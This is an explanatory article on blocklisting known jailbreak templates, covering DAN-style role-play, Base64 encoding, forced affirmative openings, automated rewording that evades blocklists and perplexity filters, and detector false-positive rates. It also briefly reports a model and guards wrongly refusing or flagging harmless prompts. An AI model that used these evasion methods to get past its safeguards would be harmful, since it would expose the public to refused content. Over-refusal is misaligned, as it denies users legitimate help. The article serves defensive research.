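# Blocking known manual jailbreak templates as a patch for language model safety

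## The argument for blocking known jailbreaks, and the argument against it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a huge and varied body of text. Companies that offer these models to the public then add safety training, which uses people's preferences, and often feedback from other AI systems, to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Many companies also run filters that check what users send and what the model returns.

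A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training or filters should refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who replaces a prompt P, which the model should refuse, with a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. They count any on-topic answer as a success, even if it is inaccurate.

Many of the jailbreaks that people share online have two parts: a template, which is reusable wording with a slot in it, and a payload, which is the harmful request that goes into the slot. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines a jailbreak prompt as the template alone, and its example is a short melodramatic passage with a gap for the question. The user can fill the gap with a question about malware or fraud without changing the wording around it. A blocklist is appealing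 because a provider that recognises the template doesn't need to interpret the payload. The provider stores known templates and compares each new prompt against them.

The best-known template is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which exists in many versions. The user tells the model to role-play a character free of the usual restrictions, adds dense instructions about how the character behaves, and asks for answers in the character's name. DAN is a manual jailbreak, meaning that people wrote it.

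### Why such prompts work

Wei and colleagues propose two causes, one of which they call competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, among other things, and a prompt can force a choice between these goals. In one test, they asked GPT-4 to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, after which a refusal would read oddly. The model answered 22 percent of 32 harmful requests. When they replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, it answered 6 percent, close to the 3 percent it answered with no jailbreak. DAN exploits the same conflict by giving the model many instructions and requiring it to begin its answers in character.

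The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never addressed. For example, GPT-4 could understand requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and it answered 34 percent of the harmful ones in the main version of the test. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked this weakness because it mostly could not understand such requests.

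Both causes remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent explanation but says the reasons for particular failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. If Wei and colleagues are right, a blocklist leaves both causes in place and blocks only some of the ways to exploit them, though that could still be enough if there are few ways to do so.

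### The argument for blocking

In October 2023 Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *AutoDAN*, reported an argument of just this kind in order to attack it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Manual jailbreaks that work are few, because each takes human ingenuity to write.
2. People post them publicly, where a provider can find them as easily as anyone else.
3. A provider can therefore put them on a blocklist and turn away prompts that use them.
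4. Machines can produce jailbreaks without limit, but what they produce is gibberish, and a filter that measures perplexity (how unlikely a text looks to a language model) catches it.

If all four premises hold, a blocklist and a filter together deal with both kinds of attack. The last premise refers to the leading automated attack of the time, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in which an optimiser searches for a string of tokens (words and fragments of words) to append to a harmful request. The resulting strings look like gibberish.

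Zhu and colleagues credit the argument to "recent work". Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, both proposed the filter against GCG. The source of the blocklist proposal is less clear, and no full defence of the combined argument has turned up. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, states that manual jailbreaks are few enough to blacklist, but cites Zhu and colleagues for the point and then argues that jailbreaks are harder to stop than this suggests. *AutoDAN* by Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, a different method with the same name, starts from the same two observations, that hand-writing does not scale and that gibberish is easy to detect, but treats them as shortcomings of existing attacks that a better attack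 should overcome. The argument therefore appears mostly in papers that oppose it. A defender might have claimed less, for instance that blocking easy-to-use public prompts is worthwhile even if others get through.

### Perplexity, and the errors a filter can make

For a text *x* of *t* tokens, Alon and Kamfonas give perplexity as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

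where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token number *i* given the tokens before it. One takes the logarithm of each probability, averages them, reverses the sign and exponentiates. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The score depends on the model that computes it, which is why, as *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes, defenders commonly use one model for all prompts.

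Nearly 90 percent of the GCG strings that Alon and Kamfonas generated had a perplexity above 1,000 when scored with GPT-2, a small, early language model. But perplexity measures only fluency. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 scores for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores about 137, "This film is bad" scores about 237, and the first sentence with a stray extra "d" scores 1,045. That typo alone would put a harmless sentence above 997, the cut-off that Alon and Kamfonas found best for a plain perplexity filter.

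Three rates describe how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. The false-negative rate is the share of jailbreaks that a filter misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks. Because harmless prompts are much more common than jailbreaks, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block many of them. If a million prompts include a thousand jailbreaks, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1 percent blocks almost ten thousand harmless prompts to stop at most a thousand jailbreaks.

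Attack success rates need careful reading because researchers count attempts differently. Takemoto counts a question as broken if any of roughly 25 attempts gets a direct answer. By that measure, GPT-4 answered 46.9 percent of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all, partly because the set includes questions on topics such as political lobbying, which the model answered freely. With public manual templates, 24 per question, it answered 35.4 percent. Without the baseline, a reader would attribute that 35.4 percent to the templates.

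The best evidence for the fourth premise is the perplexity filter's performance on the attacks it was designed for. Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, and across five open models at most 1 percent of GCG prompts passed. They also gave the optimiser the extra goal of keeping perplexity low, but as they increased the weight on that goal, the attack soon did no better than a plain request.

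The perplexity filter flagged about 6 percent of normal instructions on average, and about 9 percent in a version that scores the text in short chunks. Jain and colleagues called losing one query in ten "untenable" and thought the filter more useful as a trigger for further checks. Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by adding prompt length as a second signal. Their detector caught 355 of the 359 genuine GCG attacks in its test set, but none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, which read like normal prose. Perplexity filtering therefore doesn't help with the first three premises, and the blocklist has to stop the manual templates by itself.

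### The argument against

The case for blocking assumes a division of labour, in which people write readable jailbreaks slowly and machines write unreadable ones fast. Jain and colleagues had left open whether someone would build a stronger optimiser. Zhu and colleagues presented one the following month, a method that writes fluent jailbreaks and gets them past perplexity filters. Their counterargument needs only three premises:

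1. A machine can write readable jailbreaks without practical limit.
2. Because these are fluent, a perplexity filter does not catch them.
3. Because they are new, they are not on the blocklist.

If these premises hold, both halves of the defence fail together. Later evidence supports the second premise. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that used uninterpretable tokens and poorly against one in readable language. Those tests concerned prompt injection, where the hostile instructions are in material that the model reads for a user, but readable attacks are hard for the filter to detect in both settings.

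Takemoto's attack challenges the third premise's reliance on a list of templates. It has the target model reword the harmful question in milder language, so there is no template for the list to match. The range of attacks has since widened. *TERM* (2026) tests a new defence against seven families of attacks, which include not only hand-crafted templates but also encoded instructions and requests in other languages.

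The objection does not depend on automation, since people can also reword a template by hand. Liu and colleagues had made a simpler version of it in May 2023, arguing that OpenAI's stricter rules against known prompts could not end jailbreaks because natural language offers many ways to say the same thing. Automation reduces the work of producing new prompts. Jain and colleagues considered even GCG very computationally demanding by the standards of image attacks, but Alon and Kamfonas used it to generate strings for some 1,400 prompts in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly two minutes each.

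### The step the counterargument leaves open

Variants of a known jailbreak template get past a block only if the provider's matching method treats them as different from the original. If the provider compares prompts character by character, changing a comma is enough. If the provider compares meanings, or trains an input classifier (a separate model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless before the main model answers), ten thousand rewordings may all count as the same template. Producing many variants, or readable ones, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will get past the block.

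Some evidence favours the defender, since jailbreaks may repeat the same ideas even when their wording varies. Liu and colleagues sorted 78 public jailbreaks into ten patterns and found that 97 percent of the prompts relied on some form of pretending. Zhu and colleagues observed that their machine-written prompts used strategies already common in manual ones. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique it tested, though a provider that runs only one filter may not get the same coverage.

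The main reason to doubt blocking comes from Wei and colleagues, who argue that a filter less capable than the model it protects will miss attacks that only the model can understand. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model. They also found that simple jailbreak techniques become much stronger when combined, and the number of combinations rises quickly. Whether these objections outweigh the case for blocking depends on the matching method and the attacks, so settling the question requires experiments.

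### What "workable" could mean

The two sides may also disagree because they judge a patch by different goals. The most modest goal is to stop the listed templates from working, whatever payload they carry. A more ambitious one is to stop variants and other unlisted jailbreaks as well. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023, shows how much results on the two can differ. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. A popular public persona template that succeeded on 75 percent of their harmful requests against GPT-4 succeeded on none against Claude. Yet for every request in the set, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried succeeded against Claude. Any claim about variants must also specify how much the attacker knows about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) distinguishes attackers who are unaware of a defence, those who know that one exists,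 and those who know its exact rule, but its experiments test only unaware attackers.

A workable patch must also avoid refusing ordinary users' harmless requests. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request when it was wrapped in one of the role-play templates. Such refusals may be tolerable when the template is a notorious jailbreak, but not if they extend to role-play in general. This goal conflicts with catching variants, as *DoubtProbe* (2026) warns that broadening a safeguard's coverage may make it more conservative and so increase refusals of benign prompts.

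Finally, the patch has to arrive quickly. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's defences keep blocking old versions of DAN while users keep producing new ones. If a block stops each template a month after the template's release, attackers have a month to use each one. An attack success rate measured on a fixed collection of old prompts does not show that delay. Measuring it requires knowing when each template appeared and when the block began to stop it.

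## Collecting the known templates: how many there are and what a list misses

A provider has to find known templates before it can block them, and the argument for blocking assumes that the ones that work are few and public. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, which makes it possible to check both assumptions.

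### A year of shared prompts

The researchers used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat communities joined through an invite link), three websites that gather prompts, and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels. On Discord, for example, they took posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", extracted the prompts and reviewed them by hand. They collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. Three people who independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts agreed almost perfectly, so human readers can evidently tell jailbreaks from other prompts. The method would miss many jailbreaks posted without a tag.

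A total of 1,405 is about four new texts a day, which a small team could read and a computer could easily store. In that sense the first premise holds, but it concerns jailbreaks that work, and people also post ones that don't. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most authors were amateurs whose prompts might be unreliable. They tested 55 prompts from the most common families on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and 37 succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. As in Takemoto's tests, some questions often got answers without any jailbreak, so that figure somewhat overstates what the templates achieved. Less popular templates may do worse.

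The evidence supports the second premise less well. A third of the jailbreaks (469) came from Discord. The researchers found the servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results. A provider could do the same, but it would miss any server whose owners had kept it out of the directory.

Following the most active authors would not have been enough either. Only 28 accounts kept producing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and together they wrote less than a fifth of the total, an average of nine prompts each.

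### How templates spread

To see how templates developed, Shen and colleagues measured how similar each pair of jailbreaks was by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find groups of jailbreaks with many links among them. This gave 131 groups of similar texts, which they call "communities".

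About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, such a cluster appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger clusters reached seven sources and 24 accounts, and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt templates that prove effective, while the rest soon disappear. One of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. These durations measure how long people kept sharing a template, which may differ from how long it worked.

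The cluster that contains the original DAN prompt first appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Templates usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. A provider that collected templates only from websites would therefore have found them about three weeks late.

From September 2023, websites became the main source, supplying more than 75 percent of the jailbreaks. Two of the eleven largest clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users share prompts. A provider that searched only Reddit and Discord would have missed both clusters.

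The slowest to spread was a cluster that the researchers named "Anarchy", whose prompts push a model towards amoral answers. It took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because the people sharing these prompts asked others not to post them on public platforms, where they might attract attention. Researchers can measure such a delay only if the prompts eventually appear on another platform. If other groups never let their templates spread, those templates are missing from the data, and the measured average lag is too short.

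### Why the counts disagree

Other collections differ widely in size. Liu and colleagues took their 78 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on how well each prompt worked against ChatGPT. The site claimed to have the largest collection on the internet, but it stopped updating after May 2023. Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from it, less than 6 percent of the jailbreak prompts they found. Even the full contents of the best-known public list would have been a poor guide to the jailbreaks in circulation by the end of 2023.

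*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studied what people type into chatbots rather than what they post. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two published logs of real chats, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand. GPT-4 then searched all 16,854 prompts for these tactics and new ones, and the researchers merged tactics with similar definitions.

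The largest recent collection is JailbreakDB, which Hong, Wu and colleagues assembled from 48 existing sources (*SoK*, 2025). The table shows how much the totals depend on what each group counted.

| What the researchers counted | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled as jailbreaks, including plain harmful requests | 445,752 | Hong and colleagues |
| Every use of a tactic in real chats | 105,438 | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
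| Distinct tactics in those chats | 5,688 | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| Jailbreak texts shared online in about a year | 1,405 | Shen and colleagues |
| Clusters of similarly worded texts | 131 | Shen and colleagues |
| Broad patterns in 78 texts | 10 | Liu and colleagues |

The top figure is the least useful for building a blocklist. JailbreakDB counts a harmful request as a jailbreak even if the user makes it directly, without a template, but it marks which prompts use a technique, so a defender can remove the others. Its total also includes prompts from automated attack methods.

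The gap between 5,688 tactics and ten patterns is mostly due to how finely each study divides jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues use broad patterns, such as role-play. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a tactic can be as small as putting a content warning before the harmful material or presenting it as a joke, and the average prompt contains about six tactics. Using the same method, the WildTeaming researchers found 510 distinct tactics in 666 DAN-type prompts. Shen and colleagues, who grouped prompts by comparing their wording, found only 131 clusters in a collection twice that size.

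These totals also depend on how similar two items must be before the software merges them. The two chat logs gave 2,526 and 3,903 tactics separately and 5,688 together, so they had relatively few in common, and a third log would probably add more. Users may be very inventive, or GPT-4 may often describe one trick in several ways. Many of the tactics may also be weak, since the prompts only had to succeed against a model with little safety training. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports more than 13,000 tactics in the project's released data, so even one project's material has no agreed count.

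If the block compares wording, the counts that matter are those of texts and clusters, which are manageable. To stop the underlying techniques, a provider needs examples of each one, and no one has shown that the list of techniques is complete. The number of texts on the provider's list doesn't show how many techniques it covers, because a thousand added texts could all use the same one.

Combining collections makes the problem worse, because they often share material. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses Shen and colleagues' 1,405 prompts and Liu and colleagues' 78, both of which draw on JailbreakChat. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a detector on one public dataset and took its test prompts from the collection that had supplied that dataset's jailbreaks. The paper describes the test prompts as distinct from the training data, but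 because the two sets share a source, a defender should compare their texts before trusting the split. A detector can appear to recognize new jailbreaks when it has already seen them in training.

### What a public list cannot contain

Some prolific jailbreakers publish their work. *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, features a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who helps lead a 28-member collective devoted to transparency and open-source AI security. Failure First, a small project that tests jailbreaks, counted 149 prompts for 40 platforms in Pliny's public library, which a provider can copy in minutes.

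Other people keep their jailbreaks private, partly to make money from them. In June 2026, the security firm ZeroFox reported in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* that a user of a criminal forum had described cheap jailbreak prompts on sale through Telegram channels and bots. The firm itself saw offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and other models, though these may not work. Sellers can also hide the prompt inside a service. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool don't need to see the jailbreak, and its owner loses the product if the model provider finds and blocks it.

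Researchers who report a jailbreak to an AI company may have to keep it secret from others. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The company can add a reported jailbreak to its own list, but the researcher may not be free to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members share such information, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to reveal how much they use it.

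Secrecy has a purpose, since publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix would let attackers use it. But reporting it privately doesn't guarantee a fix. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. The evidence included redacted signs that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

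Even jailbreaks that do become public can take a long time to do so. A catalogue entry from 0DIN (2026), a company that runs a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities, lists a disclosure date of July 15, 2025 and a publication date of April 6, 2026. For almost nine months, a defender who relied on public sources could not have listed a jailbreak that affected 18 models from seven companies.

The jailbreaks missing from a list may well be better than the public ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, through Anthropic's reward programme or at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and only some came from academic papers. Each applies a fixed template, in some cases with a cipher, and none needs a language model to construct it. A blocklist could therefore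 store these jailbreaks if the provider had a copy.

A public list also lacks prompts that someone writes for one request and never shares. A provider has an advantage over outside researchers in finding these, because it can search its own logs. When *WildTeaming at Scale* searched chat logs for jailbreaks, it included conversations in which the moderation tool had flagged only the model's response, because the tool sometimes missed subtly harmful prompts. A provider that searches only for suspicious prompts will tend to find the jailbreaks that its filters can already recognise.

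### What to record about each template

A provider can use JailbreakDB as a starting point for its own records. The database has five columns: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the user's prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak, where it came from, and whether it uses a technique. The last column holds only a yes or a no, and no column lists dates or affected models. A defender maintaining a block needs more detail in four areas.

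The first is the text, which the provider should keep both in its original wording and in a copy with the payload replaced by an empty slot, so that later comparisons don't depend on the first user's harmful request. If the jailbreak uses a cipher, the entry should include the encoding scheme, since the same template looks entirely different under another scheme.

The next thing to record is the technique, or usually several, because one prompt can combine role-play with a fake change of settings and a demand that the model never refuse. Labels at two levels would help. A broad pattern, such as those of Liu and colleagues, would show which families the list covers, and a finer description would show what is new about the entry.

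The list should record when each template first appeared anywhere, when the provider found it, and when the block began to stop it. The first date is often only an estimate, as it is for the Anarchy cluster.

Finally, the entry should list the exact model versions the jailbreak was tested on, with the success rate on each and the rate for the same requests without the template. 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Claude Fable 5, where testing ended early because 0DIN lost access to the model. An entry marked only "works on Claude" may therefore not be true of every version.

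## Matching prompts against the list without blocking ordinary users

A provider with a list of templates must decide how closely a prompt has to resemble one before the system flags it. A rule loose enough to catch reworded copies will also flag some harmless prompts. Methods range from comparing exact text to training a classifier, and products often combine several.

### Exact text

The strictest method looks for a template's exact wording. To do this quickly, a provider can store a hash of each text, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its characters. Identical texts always have the same hash, but even a small edit produces a different one. Hashing the whole prompt doesn't work because the payload changes each time, so the provider has to hash the fixed passages around it, or split the text into sentences and hash each one. Converting the text to lower case and removing extra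 spaces first keeps changes in capitalization or added spaces from preventing a match.

Exact matching takes almost no compute and rarely flags a prompt by accident, though it will flag someone who pastes in a known jailbreak to ask about it. fr0gger's *NOVA*, an open-source system for writing detection rules, lets a defender list exact phrases alongside broader checks. ActiveFence's *SPIRE*, a commercial detector, uses exact matching for known patterns and a similarity search for reworded ones.

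Exact matching is fragile because a blocklist that holds one version of a template's full text stops only that version. If someone writes three interchangeable wordings for each sentence of a 20-sentence template, those 60 sentences can be combined into 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

Most of these versions share several sentences with the one the provider knows. Suppose the provider hashes that version's 20 sentences. A version assembled at random has a one-in-three chance of repeating each sentence, so it repeats between six and seven on average. Flagging any prompt with at least three of the known sentences would catch 98 percent of random versions. But an attacker who knows which version is on the list can choose from the 2²⁰ versions, about a million, that share none of its sentences. To catch those, the provider needs a method that recognises wordings it has never seen.

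### Regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that can match many different texts, such as any of several verbs followed within a few words by any of several nouns. A single long regex could cover all 3.5 billion versions in the example, but only if its author knew or guessed every alternative wording.

*Security scanner for LLM prompts*, by the developer known as deadbits, documents Vigil, an experimental open tool that checks prompts against known jailbreak patterns. Vigil uses YARA, a rule format that security analysts developed to identify malware, alongside other detectors.

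Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 hand-written patterns covering ten kinds of attack. Attacks made up 99.2 percent of the prompts the patterns flagged, but the patterns caught only 14.1 percent of all attacks. Results vary widely with the test material. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran one set of regex detectors on two collections. The set caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in the collection dominated by direct commands to override earlier instructions, and 1 of 60 in the one dominated by paraphrases. Both papers are mainly about prompt injection, but regexes depend on recurring phrases to detect jailbreaks too. The patterns run in under a millisecond, so most of the work is writing and updating them.

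### Overlap between word sequences

A more tolerant method measures how much of a stored text reappears in the new prompt in the same order. Munirathinam adapted an algorithm that biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. The adapted version adds three points for each matching word and two for a synonym, and subtracts one for each unrelated or inserted word.

A stored phrase of four words can therefore score at most 12. A version that replaces all four words with listed synonyms scores 8, or 67 percent of the maximum. A word-for-word copy with five filler words in the middle scores 7, or 58 percent. If the detector measures scores as a share of the maximum, Munirathinam's threshold of 0.6 catches the synonym version but misses the padded copy.

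The detector compares prompts with 187 stored sequences and uses 15 groups of synonyms. Adding it to the regexes raised the number of paraphrased attacks caught from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. On another 339 harmless prompts, all containing words common in attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. Attacks that use synonyms outside the 15 groups or put sentences in a new order still get through. The detector also takes more computation than a hash lookup, because the work grows with the length of the prompt and with the length and number of the stored sequences.

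### Similarity of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The embedding model that produces it has learned from many examples to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

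To check a prompt *x*, the provider computes its embedding *f*(*x*) and compares it with the stored embedding *c* of every entry in the list *C*. If all the arrows have length 1, the score is

$$s(x)=\max_{c\in C} f(x)^{\top}c$$

The system flags a prompt if its closest match scores above a threshold. Each check takes one pass through the embedding model and a search of the stored lists, and nobody has to write a pattern or train a classifier.

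Such a matcher doesn't need to store 3.5 billion versions of a template. If the wordings are interchangeable, all the versions should have similar embeddings, and one stored copy may cover most of them. Full coverage depends on how far the most distant version lies from the nearest stored entry. In Vigil's sample output, an exact copy of a short stored phrase has a distance of almost zero, and replacing one word with a synonym raises it to only 0.03 to 0.07. A 20-sentence template may move further if every sentence changes, but the number of possible versions doesn't indicate how far.

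In a test reported in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a language model repeatedly reworded 1,440 jailbreaks, stopping on each once its similarity to a stored list fell below the threshold for a match. Of these, 232 (16.1 percent) got past the list. A second check stopped most of those, and 20 of the original 1,440 (1.4 percent) made the target model misbehave, compared with 4.9 percent without rewording. The paper suggests that moving a prompt away from known jailbreaks may also remove what made it work. However, the test stopped rewording a prompt once it evaded the list, whereas a determined attacker would keep going until a version also worked.

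Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, compared prompts with a fixed list of 13,811 English attacks. On a test set of mostly templated attacks, their main embedding model caught 91.9 percent while flagging at most 1 percent of harmless prompts. It still caught 79 to 88 percent when the attacks were machine-translated into Russian, Chinese or Arabic, so an English list can partly protect users of other languages. But it caught only 3.3 percent of a more varied set of unsafe English prompts. Some of those prompts don't follow any familiar template, and a list of templates isn't designed to catch them.

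Adding entries can also cause more false alarms. A prompt's score is its highest similarity to any entry, so a new entry can raise the score but never lower it. In one of Alanova and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the list caught 94.8 percent of attacks and flagged 63.2 percent of harmless prompts, while the full list caught 98.1 percent and flagged 80.1 percent. A provider therefore has to recheck its threshold as its list grows, and raising the threshold to reduce false alarms will let some reworded templates through.

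Long prompts are also harder to match, because a single embedding has to represent the whole text and some embedding models read only the first 512 tokens. ActiveFence extracts the malicious fragments from the attacks it collects and stores embeddings of those, which helps when a prompt contains a known fragment within otherwise harmless text.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and gives each new prompt a score. It can pick up features that many templates share, so it can detect a jailbreak that doesn't closely resemble any one entry on the list. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) compared classifiers with a lookup that gives each prompt the label of the nearest stored prompt, jailbreak or harmless. The lookup missed 12.0 percent of jailbreaks and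 flagged 3.1 percent of harmless prompts. Their best classifier, which used embeddings as its input, missed more jailbreaks (21.9 percent) but flagged only 0.9 percent of harmless prompts.

The same classifier missed 4.3 percent of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, which Galinkin and Sablotny consider the most realistic test. But that collection had supplied 1,405 of the 1,580 jailbreaks they drew their training data from. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations, the classifier missed 81.3 percent. A low error rate on familiar jailbreaks is still useful for blocking listed templates. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* describes a cleaner test of unfamiliar ones. The researchers left all jailbreaks of one type out of the training data and tested on that type. They concluded that performance would probably drop for some types, depending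 on how closely they resembled those in the training data.

A classifier can be small. Corll trained one on fragments of three to five characters, and it gives each fragment a weight and adds up the weights. Such fragments often survive when an attacker puts spaces between letters or encodes part of the text. On 524 test prompts, Corll's classifier caught 96.0 percent of attacks, taking well under a millisecond per prompt. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural network from Meta, caught 44.4 percent and typically took 49 milliseconds. Corll's classifier had the advantage of being trained on data built for the same task. It also raised more false alarms, flagging 31 of the 276 harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.

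A provider can also fine-tune a guard on its own list. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compares this with four other methods for blocking new jailbreaks from a few examples. The best detector depends on the traffic. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that neural classifiers were strongest overall, but no detector came first in every setting. They also warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.99 can carry more than a 1 percent chance of error.

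### How many false alarms to expect

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) report in *JailbreaksOverTime* a detector that catches 99.7 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. Suppose again, for illustration, that 1,000 of one million prompts are jailbreaks. The detector would flag 997 jailbreaks and 999 harmless prompts, so slightly more than half of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

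At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, as in the earlier example, the false alarms rise to 9,990, and about 91 percent of the flagged prompts are harmless. That share also rises when jailbreaks are rarer. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, even a detector with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate gives about ten false alarms for every hit.

Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a far larger share of jailbreaks than ordinary traffic does. In Corll's test, almost half the prompts were attacks, and 88.5 percent of those the small classifier flagged were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack in 1,000 prompts, the classifier would catch 960 attacks in a million prompts and flag about 112,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, since Corll's harmless examples include text about security, but the share of flagged prompts that were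 attacks would still be far below 88.5 percent.

Under the same assumptions, Galinkin and Sablotny's classifier would miss about 100 more jailbreaks than their nearest-match lookup, but would wrongly flag about 22,000 fewer harmless prompts. That may be a good tradeoff for a general chatbot. If a single successful jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, the provider may prefer the lookup despite its extra false alarms.

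### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

False alarms affect some users more than others. A guard trained on attacks can learn to react to words that are common in them, such as "ignore", which programmers also use when asking about warnings in their code. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure how often such words cause false alarms. They collected words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts, and a language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant ones. A language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The test has 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

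The table gives Li and Liu's results for five guards and for GPT-4o, a general language model that they asked to judge the prompts. InjecGuard is their own guard.

| Detector | Flagged NotInject prompts | Flagged other harmless prompts | Caught attacks | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
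| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |

Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack largely because it flagged nearly every prompt. Llama Guard 3 flagged few prompts and caught few attacks, but it is designed to detect harmful content, and the attacks in this test were prompt injections.

Li and Liu also found a way to reduce the bias. They fed the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data, and retrained the guard from scratch. The retrained guard flagged 12.7 percent of NotInject prompts, down from 35.7 percent, and caught slightly more attacks.

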